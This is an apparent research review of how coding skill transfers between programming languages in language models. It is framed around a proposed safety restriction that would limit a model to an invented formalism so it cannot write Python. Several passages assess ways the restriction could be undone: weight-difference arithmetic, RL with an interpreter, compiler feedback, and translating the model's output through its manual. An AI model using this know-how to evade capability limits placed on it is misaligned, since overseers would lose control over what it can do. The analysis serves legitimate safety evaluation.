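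This account fits the success of parallel programs, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often equivalent programs occur in pretraining data. Some sources contain many, such as the Codeforces submissions they used for the judging task, which solve a shared set of problems in many languages. Athiwaratkun and colleagues attributed transfer in their "single-language" models to stray code in other languages, but a snippet of JavaScript inside a Python file usually does a different job from the Python around it, so the two are rarely equivalent.

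If the account is right, a developer could reduce transfer by keeping the restricted formalism and Python out of the same documents, and by not using the formalism for tasks people usually do in Python. But the restriction is meant to produce a model that does useful work, and avoiding those tasks would exclude much of that work.

### What models share between languages

Wu and colleagues also examined whether the model's internal states are similar for equivalent programs. They gave the model 312 programs that solve different problems, along with translations into Go, PHP and Ruby, and recorded its internal state at each layer, one of the successive stages of processing. They represented each program as a list of numbers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely two lists point in the same direction.

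High similarity could just mean that the model represents all code in much the same way. To rule this out, they used two measures. Retrieval accuracy is how often a program is closer to its own translation than to every other program in that language. Adjusted similarity is the similarity of a translated pair minus that of an unrelated pair. On both measures, fine-tuning on eight languages brought equivalent programs closer together than fine-tuning on one, and using parallel programs brought them closer still. The effect was largest in the middle layers. The highest retrieval accuracy was no more than about 60%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

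Other studies have found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses a technique called the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce if processing stopped at a given layer. Partway through the layers, English words and programming keywords appear and at first rank above the word the model eventually writes. The study also finds neurons (small units within each layer) that respond to particular languages. In Llama 3.1, it finds them for most languages but not for Java and C#, which the model handles much as it does other languages.

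*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* disables neurons to see what the model can no longer do. Some neurons matter mainly for one language, while others matter for writing code in general. This is stronger evidence than similarity, because it shows that the model uses the shared parts when it writes programs.

The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (Utpala, Gu and Chen, 2024) as evidence that code models represent different languages in a fragmented way, which they think may limit transfer.

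In *Beyond Language Boundaries*, Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted 19 programming languages into families by how similarly a code model represents them internally. They compared the model's representations of 2,100 short snippets per language, which GPT-4o wrote to cover 21 features such as loops, lists and error handling. C, C++, Java and Swift were close to each other, Python and Java were further apart, and Go had the highest overall similarity to the other languages. The researchers chose only features that all 19 languages can express, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes languages different.

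Programming language families seem to be useful in practice. Training on Java improved a model's English summaries of Swift code by about 20% on BLEU-4, a score based on how many short word sequences match a reference text.

### Sharing a representation and having a skill

A model can recognise that two programs do the same thing without being able to write either, so these studies don't show that a model which learns to program in one language can program in all of them. The parallel version of Llama could often pick out a solution's translation from 312 candidates, yet it solved fewer than one in ten contest problems in the target languages.

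Similarity to other languages also doesn't guarantee that RL will transfer. Go was the central language in the comparison by Yun and colleagues, but it was one of the three targets that gained little from RL in other languages. The two studies looked at different models, so their findings don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to test what a model can do rather than infer it from language similarity.

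Wu and colleagues link clustering to transfer, but their evidence is also a correlation across a handful of fine-tuned models. Training on parallel programs could have improved clustering and transfer separately. A better test would be to disrupt the shared representation and see whether transfer falls.

The main problem for the restriction is that all of these models had already read code in many languages, and that mixture may have produced their shared middle layers. A model trained only on one invented formalism would have no representation of Python to line up with it. But if its middle layers learned general ideas such as sorting and searching, it might only have to learn how to read and write those ideas in Python, and so would learn Python faster than a model that had never seen code. Looking inside the model can suggest this, but confirming it would require training the model on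 Python.

### Newer and stronger models

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only an 8-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Clean tests on stronger models are hard to find, partly because developers have little reason to limit RL training to one language. For example, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's team extended its RL tasks to several languages.

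The 2026 work that does address the question partly agrees with Wu and colleagues. *GXPO* reports that RL methods centred on Python generalise weakly to other languages. Its remedy, applied during RL instead of before it, is to have the model attempt each problem in several languages and to compare the attempts within and across languages. This beat standard RL on several open models, with the largest gains in languages such as Go, PHP, Ruby and Perl.

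Results from reasoning models suggest more transfer. Ivanova and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium reasoning effort. The medium setting raised its score from 56% to 71% in Python, from 52% to 70% in Go and from 53% to 70% in Ruby. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help as much in Go and Ruby as in Python. The comparison doesn't show which languages OpenAI used for RL, but it suggests that experiments on models that don't reason may understate transfer.

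Transfer also looks better when the task is to read code. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fine-tuning and then RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict a program's output. Without further training, the model's score in other languages rose from 29% to 49% in Ruby and from 36% to 47% in C++, but only from 43% to 45% in Rust. The average gain over 17 languages was 3 points. The improvement carried over much less to writing code, where the score rose from 72.2% to 72.4%.

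Translation is another favourable case. *CodePivot* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model of the same size only to translate Python into nine other languages. The model also got better at translating between those nine languages, and it outperformed a version trained on every direction. Python seems to have served as a common reference point. But the model practised writing all nine languages, so the result shows transfer only to new pairings of languages, not to an untrained language.

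For agents that work on whole software projects, a tool can supply some of the knowledge that fails to transfer. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) fine-tunes small models on records of a larger model finding the relevant code in Python projects, then tests them on projects in seven other languages. Some of the agents search for exact text, so they have to guess what the code looks like. Others describe what they want in English, and a search program that handles many languages finds it. After training only on Python, the agents with English search scored 29 points higher on average than those with exact-text search, and the limited training hurt their scores much less. A restricted model with a similar tool might be able to find the relevant code in a Python project that it couldn't have written.

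### From Lua, Julia and R into Python

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues wanted to improve models in low-resource languages, and as a check they also tested the trained models in Python. This gives a rare measurement in the direction that matters for the restriction. They ran RL on 5,369 contest problems in one language at a time. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent, for two Qwen 3 models on a separate set of problems:

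| Model | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B before RL | 34.3 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| After RL in Lua | 33.0 | 23 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| After RL in Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22 | 3.9 |
| After RL in R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B before RL | 33.5 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| After RL in Lua | 34.3 | 25 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| After RL in Julia | 33.8 | 8.3 | 25 | 7.0 |
| After RL in R | 34.5 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 19 |

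RL roughly doubled scores in Lua and Julia when the model trained in those languages, but Python scores hardly changed. Across the five models, the change in Python scores ranged from −2.8 to +2.3 points and averaged about +0.5. Repeating the same Lua training gave Lua scores from 20% to 23%, so the Python changes could easily be noise.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues conclude that their training does not lower performance in other languages. This is roughly true for Python, but both Qwen models got worse in every low-resource language they hadn't just been trained in, while an older model, DeepSeek Coder, improved slightly in all of them. The scores before RL in those languages are whole numbers and the later ones have decimals, so they may come from separate test runs, which could explain some of the Qwen models' decline.

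A lot of practice in Lua did not make the models better at Python, which gives the restriction some support, but the practice may not have taught them much that was useful in Python. The researchers had another model classify the mistakes in OCaml programs before and after RL in OCaml. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Faulty algorithms rose from 18% to 25%, probably because the simpler errors had been hiding them. The other four languages showed the same pattern. So the models mainly learned the details of the language, and they were already much better at solving the same problems in Python. A restricted model, by contrast, would have to learn how to solve problems in the formalism from the beginning, and problem solving is the part of the skill most likely to carry over.

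The experiment also shows that RL can work even when a model can barely write the language. Before training, the smaller Qwen model wrote only 158 working Fortran programs in about 172,000 attempts (0.09%), even with a paragraph of tips in the prompt. After one pass of RL through the problems, it scored 15% on the separate test without the tips, more than double the score of Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Sonnet 4 produced a score of only 3%.

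In experiments by Athiwaratkun and colleagues, the largest model trained only on Java had about the same success rate in Python, 0.1%, though on easier problems. Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included some Fortran, so a model that had never seen Python might not improve as quickly. But a pass@1 close to zero would not by itself show that a language restriction is hard to undo, because anyone with a set of problems and a Python interpreter could run the same kind of training.

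## New languages with almost no public code

Reinforcement learning worked in the Fortran experiment because the model already wrote a correct program occasionally. If a model always fails, there are no correct programs to reward, so it has to learn a really new language through examples, manuals, error messages or further training instead.

The studies in this section compare these methods. In all of them, a model already trained on Python and other mainstream languages learns an obscure one. The restriction depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

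### Two languages newer than the models

Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models on MoonBit and on Gleam, a language whose version 1 came out in March 2024. The training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023, and that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder ends in March 2024. Before that month, GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 in MoonBit. (Alibaba has not published a date for Qwen 3, the fourth model.)

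Nobody had made tests for these languages, so the researchers translated two well-known sets of short Python problems, using 154 problems from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP. They also put together a harder set, McEval-Hard, with the same 227 problems in nine languages. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but it knew so little Gleam and MoonBit that the researchers had to make major repairs to the tests by hand. These are some of the pass@1 scores on McEval-Hard, in percent:

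| Model | Python | Java | Racket | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 86 | 52 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 71 | 73 | 33 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70 | 65 | 28 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The models scored 59% to 89% in the two mainstream languages, 27% to 84% in the five low-resource ones, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. On the two easier problem sets, they scored up to 20% in Gleam and MoonBit, but some of those problems hardly test knowledge of the language. One asks for the volume of a cube, and because the prompt includes the first line of the function, the model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, as it would in Java.

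Most of the failures in the new languages were syntax errors. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as much as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, compared with less than 10% of failures in most of the other languages. A program that doesn't parse fails even if its algorithm is right, so a score near zero here is weak evidence of how well the models solve problems.

These models are old, and newer ones do far better in MoonBit. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build whole systems in MoonBit, such as a parser for C or a decoder for zip files, from written specifications. Each task takes 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Six other models tried only the six easy tasks, and none completed more than two.

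The agents in that study had a compiler and a tenth of the tests, and they could resubmit until their program passed the hidden tests too. By 2026 they may also have seen more MoonBit in training. We therefore can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools and feedback. Some of the researchers behind *SWE-AGI* also develop MoonBit, which gives them an interest in showing that AI can use it.

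### Teaching a language with 14 million tokens

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach the older models the new languages. They first added to the prompt either the five most similar solved examples they could find or relevant passages from the documentation. To find the passages, a small model planned a solution, turned each step into a question such as "How to sort a list?", and summarised the answers it found.

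Examples worked better than documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons. They also reduced syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for documentation. Neither helped much with hard problems in Gleam, where five examples raised GPT-4o's score from 1.0% to 1.2%. In MoonBit, o3-mini's score rose from 1% to 12%.

The researchers then trained the models with public weights. For fine-tuning they needed functions with a written description, which left only 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. Further pretraining could use whole files and the official documentation, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. By comparison, Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained their single-language models on 210 billion tokens, about 15,000 times as much as the MoonBit pretraining data.

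These are Qwen 2.5 Coder's McEval-Hard scores, again in percent. The researchers put together the manual so that it covers everything the test problems need, to estimate the best that a prompt could achieve.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Tailor-made manual in the prompt | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining plus weight difference | 26.1 | 32.6 |

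Further pretraining alone gave an average score of about 16% across two models and both languages, with individual scores ranging from 4% to 26%. Alibaba releases these models in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruct version, which has also learned to follow instructions. Further pretraining tends to damage the ability to follow instructions, so the researchers used the base version. The resulting model had learned MoonBit but was a poor assistant.

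Repeating the instruction training would be expensive, and companies rarely publish the data for it. The weight-difference method avoids this with some arithmetic:

1. Train the base version further on MoonBit code.
2. Subtract each weight of the original base version from the same weight of the instruct version. The difference is what instruction training changed.
3. Add that difference to the corresponding weight of the MoonBit version.

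In symbols:

W_new = W_MoonBit + (W_instruct − W_base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base version, 0.53 in the instruct version and 0.46 after the MoonBit training, the new model gets 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. The method only works with versions of the same model, since the weights of unrelated models don't correspond. It requires no further training, and an ordinary processor can do the arithmetic.

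This raised Qwen 2.5 Coder to 26% in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit. The MoonBit score is about the same as the model's score in Racket, although Racket has 22,200 public repositories and the MoonBit training data came from 262. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, improved from 4% to 22% in Gleam but stayed at 20% in MoonBit.

The smaller model's improvement in Gleam is good evidence of transfer. Alibaba's instruction training probably included little or no Gleam, but adding its effects to a model that had just learned some Gleam made that model five times as successful on hard problems. Some of the improvement may come from following the prompt better. For Qwen 3, the added effects also include those of learning to reason before answering, which is likely to help in any language.

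Someone who had the base and instruct versions of a restricted model could try the same thing with Python, and would have far more than 14 million tokens to use. The Qwen models had an advantage, though, because they could already write code in many languages that resemble Gleam and MoonBit.

After fine-tuning or further pretraining, syntax errors accounted for fewer than 20% of failures. The rest were programs that parsed but crashed or failed a test. These failures can come from faulty algorithms or from calls to library functions that don't exist, so the breakdown doesn't show whether the models lacked reasoning or just knowledge of the libraries.

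### Learning from manuals and error messages

A model that has only a manual in its prompt can't check whether its program compiles. In the study of Cangjie, Shen and colleagues used an agent that could run any piece of code, browse the manual's table of contents, search the text by meaning, look up a data type, and submit a solution to a set of public tests. A separate set of private tests determined the score.

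The test used 155 problems translated from HumanEval. The table shows the outcomes, as percentages of problems, for programs written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and by a much smaller model fine-tuned for Cangjie. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Correct | Compiled but wrong | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.7 | 1.3 | 91.0 |
| One search of the manual | 46.5 | 4.5 | 49.0 |
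| Up to five searches | 52.9 | 4.5 | 42.6 |
| Agent that cannot run code | 53.5 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Full agent | 73.5 | 7.1 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuned 6.7B model | 34.8 | 12.3 | 52.9 |

Qwen3-Max's programs were usually correct when they compiled. The model knew how to solve most of the problems but needed to learn how to write the solutions in Cangjie. Its score rose to 53% when it could search the manual and to 73% when it could run code. An agent that couldn't run code did hardly any better than a model that could only search.

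The study's other tasks support this reading. DeepSeek-V3.2 translated none of 165 Java programs into Cangjie without help, but repaired 18 of 32 faulty Cangjie programs. A repair prompt already contains a nearly complete program in the right syntax, so the model can use its general debugging skill.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best results with the full agent, 82% on the first task. It also solved 45% with no help, so it had probably seen some Cangjie in training. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of learning from scratch than those of the other two models.

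Shen and colleagues conclude that, for a language with so little code, letting a model learn during use works better than fine-tuning. Their comparison isn't a fair test of this, because the fine-tuned models have about 7 billion parameters and the agents, which learn during use, run on far larger models. When translating Java to Cangjie, a fine-tuned model produced code that compiled more often than Qwen3-Max with the full agent (85% compared with 80%), but more of its translations compiled and did the wrong thing (24% compared with 8%).

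Error messages made an even bigger difference for Idris, a language whose compiler can check facts such as the exact length of a list. Idris is not new, but it has only 2,275 public repositories. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the 56 Idris exercises on Exercism, a website for practising programming. It solved 39% in one attempt, against 90% of the matching exercises in Python and 74% in Erlang. They then tried several kinds of help on the exercises it had failed:

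| Help | Exercises solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests reported by the website, one or five rounds | 27 |
| Guide to common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| Official manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

(The paper also gives the number of unsolved exercises at the start as 33, which would make the first figure 23.)

Two-thirds of the roughly 355 compiler errors in GPT-5's first attempts were undefined or ambiguous names, often caused by a missing import or a clash with the standard library. Syntax errors made up about 15%, and only 11 errors were type mismatches. Once a program compiled, it usually needed few further rounds to pass the tests. As with Cangjie, GPT-5's main problem was not knowing the language and its library, and the compiler's error messages showed which piece was missing.

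The final 96% is not directly comparable with the 90% in Python, where GPT-5 had only one attempt. The best-scoring method allowed 20 rounds while the others allowed at most five, and nobody ran 20 rounds without compiler messages as a control. The extra rounds probably don't explain the whole gain, since five rounds of test results were no better than one. Li and Krishnamachari also warn that GPT-5 may have seen solutions to these exercises in training.

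Still, the method is simple, and the person running it doesn't need to know the language. According to ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*, the researchers couldn't write Idris themselves, and Li had expected an improvement of about 10%.

This is a problem for the restriction, because Python has a free interpreter, detailed error messages and excellent manuals. If a restricted model could solve problems and read English, it might learn much of Python's syntax and library in the same way. But it would start from one strange formalism, whereas GPT-5 already knew some Idris and many other languages. Feedback also doesn't help every model. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* found that in Brainfuck and other esoteric languages, extra interpreter runs improved strong agents but did little for weak ones.

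### Making training data that a program can check

Even if a model writes correct programs only occasionally, a computer can pick those out and use them as training data. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues developed an early version of this method, MultiPL-T, for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket (*Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, 2023).

The researchers started with 22 million Python functions and kept about 133,000 that had a description, looked well formed and had good model-written tests. StarCoderBase, a 15-billion-parameter model, then tried 50 times to translate each function into the target language (100 times for OCaml). A simple conventional program translated the tests, and only translations that passed them were kept as training data. Removing near-duplicates left between 38,000 and 48,000 functions per language.

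Fine-tuning StarCoderBase on its own successful translations raised its pass@1 from 12% to 21% in Racket, from 7% to 20% in OCaml and from 21% to 35% in Julia. Fine-tuning the largest Code Llama, a much bigger and better model, on the same data raised its pass@1 in Racket from 22% to 33%.

When Cassano and colleagues trained StarCoderBase on Racket translations without testing them, it didn't improve. A version with 1 billion parameters gained about 4 points, compared with nearly 7 from tested translations. They also fine-tuned the small version on the original Python functions, and its Python score stayed at 15%. It had already seen those functions, so the translations' benefit seems to have come from showing it familiar solutions in an unfamiliar language.

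Cassano and colleagues did not count syntax and reasoning errors separately, but four of the five Racket programs they print from StarCoderBase before fine-tuning have bugs. Two call helper functions that don't exist, much like GPT-5's errors with missing names in Idris, and another relies on a wrong assumption about what a library function returns. After fine-tuning, the small version of the model wrote correct Racket more often, but its style was slightly like Python's, sometimes using loops where a Racket programmer would prefer recursion.

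The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and Cassano and colleagues thought it unlikely to work unchanged for a language the model had never seen. FORM, which particle physicists have used since the 1980s to process huge algebraic formulas, is closer to that case because models have seen very little of it. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) asked several open models to write FORM programs from 100 instructions, without documentation. None of the models wrote a program that ran, including the largest, which has 756 billion parameters.

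The models did better on another set of problems, which were more self-contained and closer to ordinary symbolic algebra. Of the 22 with an answer that FORM could check, the three largest models solved seven, eight and nine, still without documentation. They had probably seen some FORM in training, and could use what they knew when a task didn't depend on the language's peculiarities. A score of zero can therefore depend on the choice of problems, so anyone testing whether a restricted model can write Python would need several kinds of task.

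Chargeishvili then had DeepSeek-V4 Flash write thousands of candidate programs, ran them through FORM, and had another model check that each one matched its instruction. The training set combined these with some tutorial programs and about a thousand questions and answers about the language, for a total of 4,633 examples. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The model's score on 664 fully specified calculations rose from 0% to 98%. The best of the large models reached 76% with a short guide to FORM in the prompt.

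The small model was much less reliable on freer tasks. On the 100 instructions, 83% of its programs ran, but they gave the reference result on only 18% of the tasks with a checkable answer. Many of the instructions were too vague to have a single right answer, so the true figure is probably higher. On better-specified problems from a FORM tutorial, 19 of its 44 programs ran, but only 6 were verifiably right. GLM-5.3, one of the large models, wrote 24 that ran and 8 that were right. These tests may favour the small model, since the same person designed both the tests and the training data.

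One of the small model's mistakes came from misunderstanding what a FORM statement does. When asked to add up powers of x, it wrote a sensible loop with correct syntax, but the program printed only x^5. Each `Local` statement in the loop replaces the previous total unless a `.sort` statement comes between them. FORM gives no error message for this, so compiler feedback alone would not have revealed the mistake.

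*COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used checked translations on a larger scale for COBOL, an old language that many banks still use but that has little public code. GPT-4o translated Java programs into COBOL and made up to three attempts to repair each translation using the compiler's messages. About 280,000 translations compiled. A model compared each pair of programs to catch translations that compiled but did the wrong thing, and another step translated the COBOL back into Java to check whether the result resembled the original.

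The model they trained, with 14 billion parameters, solved 49% of a set of COBOL problems, and 74% of its programs compiled. GPT-4o, which had generated much of the training data, solved 16%, and 42% of its programs compiled. Most of GPT-4o's failures were programs that didn't compile, but more than half of the programs that did compile were also wrong. COBOL lays out programs and data very differently from modern languages, which may be why programs that compiled were less likely to be correct than in Cangjie.

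The trained model correctly translated 84% of programs from COBOL to Java but only 35% from Java to COBOL. Large general-purpose models were also good at translating into Java but almost always failed to translate into COBOL.

This matters for the version of the restriction that uses an invented language with all of Python's abilities. Even if the restricted model never learned Python, someone with the language's manual could ask an ordinary model to translate the restricted model's programs into a mainstream language, which would be easier than translating into the invented one. An invented language would be harder to read than COBOL, which uses many English words and has decades of textbooks, so keeping the manual secret would be very important.

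## Coding agents working in esoteric languages

A model that knows Python can guess a good deal about MoonBit or Idris, because they are practical languages with many familiar parts. It can guess much less about Brainfuck, which has no named variables, functions or number literals.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found in March that leading models could solve hardly any simple problems in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages. By June, a follow-up study had found agents that solved nearly all of the problems in four of the five languages. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly.

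Both studies cover transfer from mainstream languages to esoteric ones, while the restriction depends on transfer in the opposite direction. But they also show how the agents made the transfer, and a restricted model might not be able to use the same method.

### How the languages work

A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. Every cell starts at 0, and a pointer marks the current one. The language has these commands:

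| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell (255 becomes 0) |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell (0 becomes 255) |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `.` | Print the current cell as a character |
| `[` | If the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
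| `]` | If the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

The program `,>,<[->+<]>.` adds two numbers. With the input values 2 and 3, it runs like this:

| Commands | What happens | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Read the first value | 2 | 0 |
| `>,` | Move right and read the second value | 2 | 3 |
| `<` | Move back to the left cell | 2 | 3 |
| `[->+<]` | First pass: take 1 from the left, add 1 to the right | 1 | 4 |
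| `[->+<]` | Second pass: the same again, and the loop ends | 0 | 5 |
| `>.` | Move right and print | 0 | 5 |

This works only if the inputs are the raw values 2 and 3. Someone who types the characters "2" and "3" gets the letter "e". Computers store typed characters as code numbers. The codes for "2" and "3" are 50 and 51, and their sum, 101, is the code for "e".

Subtracting 48 from the result would fix this case, but not longer or negative numbers. The addition problem in EsoLang-Bench has tests such as 999 plus 1 and −50 plus −25, and a cell can't hold anything above 255. Python can add the two numbers with `a + b`, but a correct program in this language has to read them digit by digit, store the digits in separate cells, handle carrying and minus signs, and convert the answer back to characters.

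A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it up, down, left or right. The program keeps its values on a stack, where commands add and remove items at the top. Befunge-98 can read and print whole numbers, so `&&+.@` is a complete program for adding two of them. It also prints a space after the answer, which a strict test may reject.

Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. If we write these as S, T and L, `SSSTSSSSSTL TLSS LLL` puts the number 65, written in binary, on a stack, prints it as the letter "A" and stops.

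A Shakespeare program reads like a play. Its characters are the variables, and each adjective doubles the value of the noun it describes, so "a big big cat" is 4. When one character tells another to "Speak your mind", the program prints the listener's value as a letter. The fifth language in the March study, Unlambda, has no variables and consists entirely of functions applied to other functions.

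### Near-zero scores in March

EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems for each language, split into four difficulty levels of 20. The Easy level includes adding two numbers and counting vowels, and the hardest level has standard algorithm exercises, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program must produce exactly the expected output on six tests.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.2 and o4-mini-high from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Every model received documentation for the language, and they tried five ways of prompting:

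- the documentation and the problem alone
- the same with three solved examples
- up to five rounds of revision, using the interpreter's output
- the same rounds, with a second call to the model that criticised the program in words
- a chain in which the model planned in pseudocode, translated the plan into code and then reviewed any failures

GPT-5.2 had the best results. These are the numbers of problems it solved out of 80, converted from the published percentages:

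| Method | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three examples | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interpreter output | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Across all models and prompting methods, scores ranged from 0% to 11%, and no model solved anything above the Easy level. The best models score 85% to 95% on ordinary benchmarks. Those benchmarks use different problems, but a revised version of the paper reports that four models each solved at least 79 of the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript.

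Solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if examples had no effect). Sharma and Chopra take this as a sign that examples mostly bring out what a model already knows rather than teach it anything new.

The evidence for that is weak. Nearly every score is close to zero, so the test could easily miss a real improvement, and GPT-5.2 did go from two solved problems to seven in Befunge-98. It is also unclear whether the examples gave away answers. The March version says they did not, but the revised version lists three of the benchmark's own problems as the examples for each language. A model that copied those solutions would have solved three problems, more than GPT-5.2 solved in Brainfuck when given the examples.

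An earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), did find a benefit. It had models attempt problems, checked the solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in Pyth, a very terse language based on Python, and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Both starting scores are much higher than any in EsoLang-Bench. Perhaps examples help once a model can already write some of the language, which would also fit the improvement in Befunge-98.

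### Memorised patterns or hard languages

Sharma and Chopra conclude that high scores in Python increasingly reflect memorisation. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page makes the stronger claim that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". They argue that because a problem needs the same algorithm in every language, a model that can reason about the algorithm should do about as well in Brainfuck as in Python. On this view, any gap shows how much the model depends on training data.

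Failing these problems may not show that a model has only memorised Python, because these languages are hard by design. Urban Müller created Brainfuck as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler and didn't aim to make programs easy to write. A good Python programmer who had to write Brainfuck from a manual, without running it, would probably fail most of these problems too, despite knowing how to program.

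Some people write large programs in Brainfuck, so the language is learnable. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter. But the researcher could keep testing and revising, while the models had at most five rounds of revision. Sharma and Chopra report no scores for human programmers.

The argument is flawed because the gap in scores measures more than unfamiliarity with a language. To solve the addition problem in Python, a model only has to write `a + b`, but in Brainfuck it also has to work out how to store digits, carry and handle signs. The revised version of the paper includes the caveat that the same algorithm can be much harder in one language than in another.

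The differences between the esoteric languages also suggest that difficulty matters, not just the scarcity of training data. Models did best in Befunge-98, even though Sharma and Chopra found only 86 GitHub repositories tagged with it, compared with 125 for Whitespace and 2,028 for Brainfuck. Models possibly did better in Befunge-98 because it has commands for reading and printing whole numbers.

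On the other hand, scarcity can produce very low scores even in languages that weren't designed to be difficult. The older models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested scored about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are meant to be pleasant to use. The languages in EsoLang-Bench are both rare and hard, so its results can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of difficulty.

In the revised version, Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics and open research problems, so hardness alone should not make scores collapse. Those results show that models can solve hard problems in a familiar notation, which is different from using a hard notation. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need something like an artificial mini-language, with control over how much of it the model saw in training.

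### Agents with files and an interpreter

Sharma, Sushrut Thorat and Chopra tested coding agents in the June follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Each agent consisted of a model and the software that lets it edit files and run commands. An agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session and could keep its files from one problem to the next.

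The agent had a short reference card for the language and could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times. It could then submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers ran each submission on six hidden tests and counted a problem as solved only if one submission passed all six. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

These are the numbers of problems solved out of 80, except for the average, which is a percentage. "GPT-5.4 xhigh" is GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to extra high.

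| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |

The researchers ran every combination of agent and language three times. The number of solved problems never varied by more than two between runs, so chance does not explain the differences between agents.

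The six models differed much more in esoteric languages than in ordinary programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in Python projects, all six scored between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 did better there than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but came last in the esoteric languages. Models with similar Python skills can differ widely in how well they apply what they know in an unfamiliar language.

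GPT-5.4 xhigh missed only one of its 320 problems on EsoLang-Bench, so the benchmark can't show whether a later model is better. Sharma and Chopra planned to update it from November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems in each round.

### Programs that print Brainfuck

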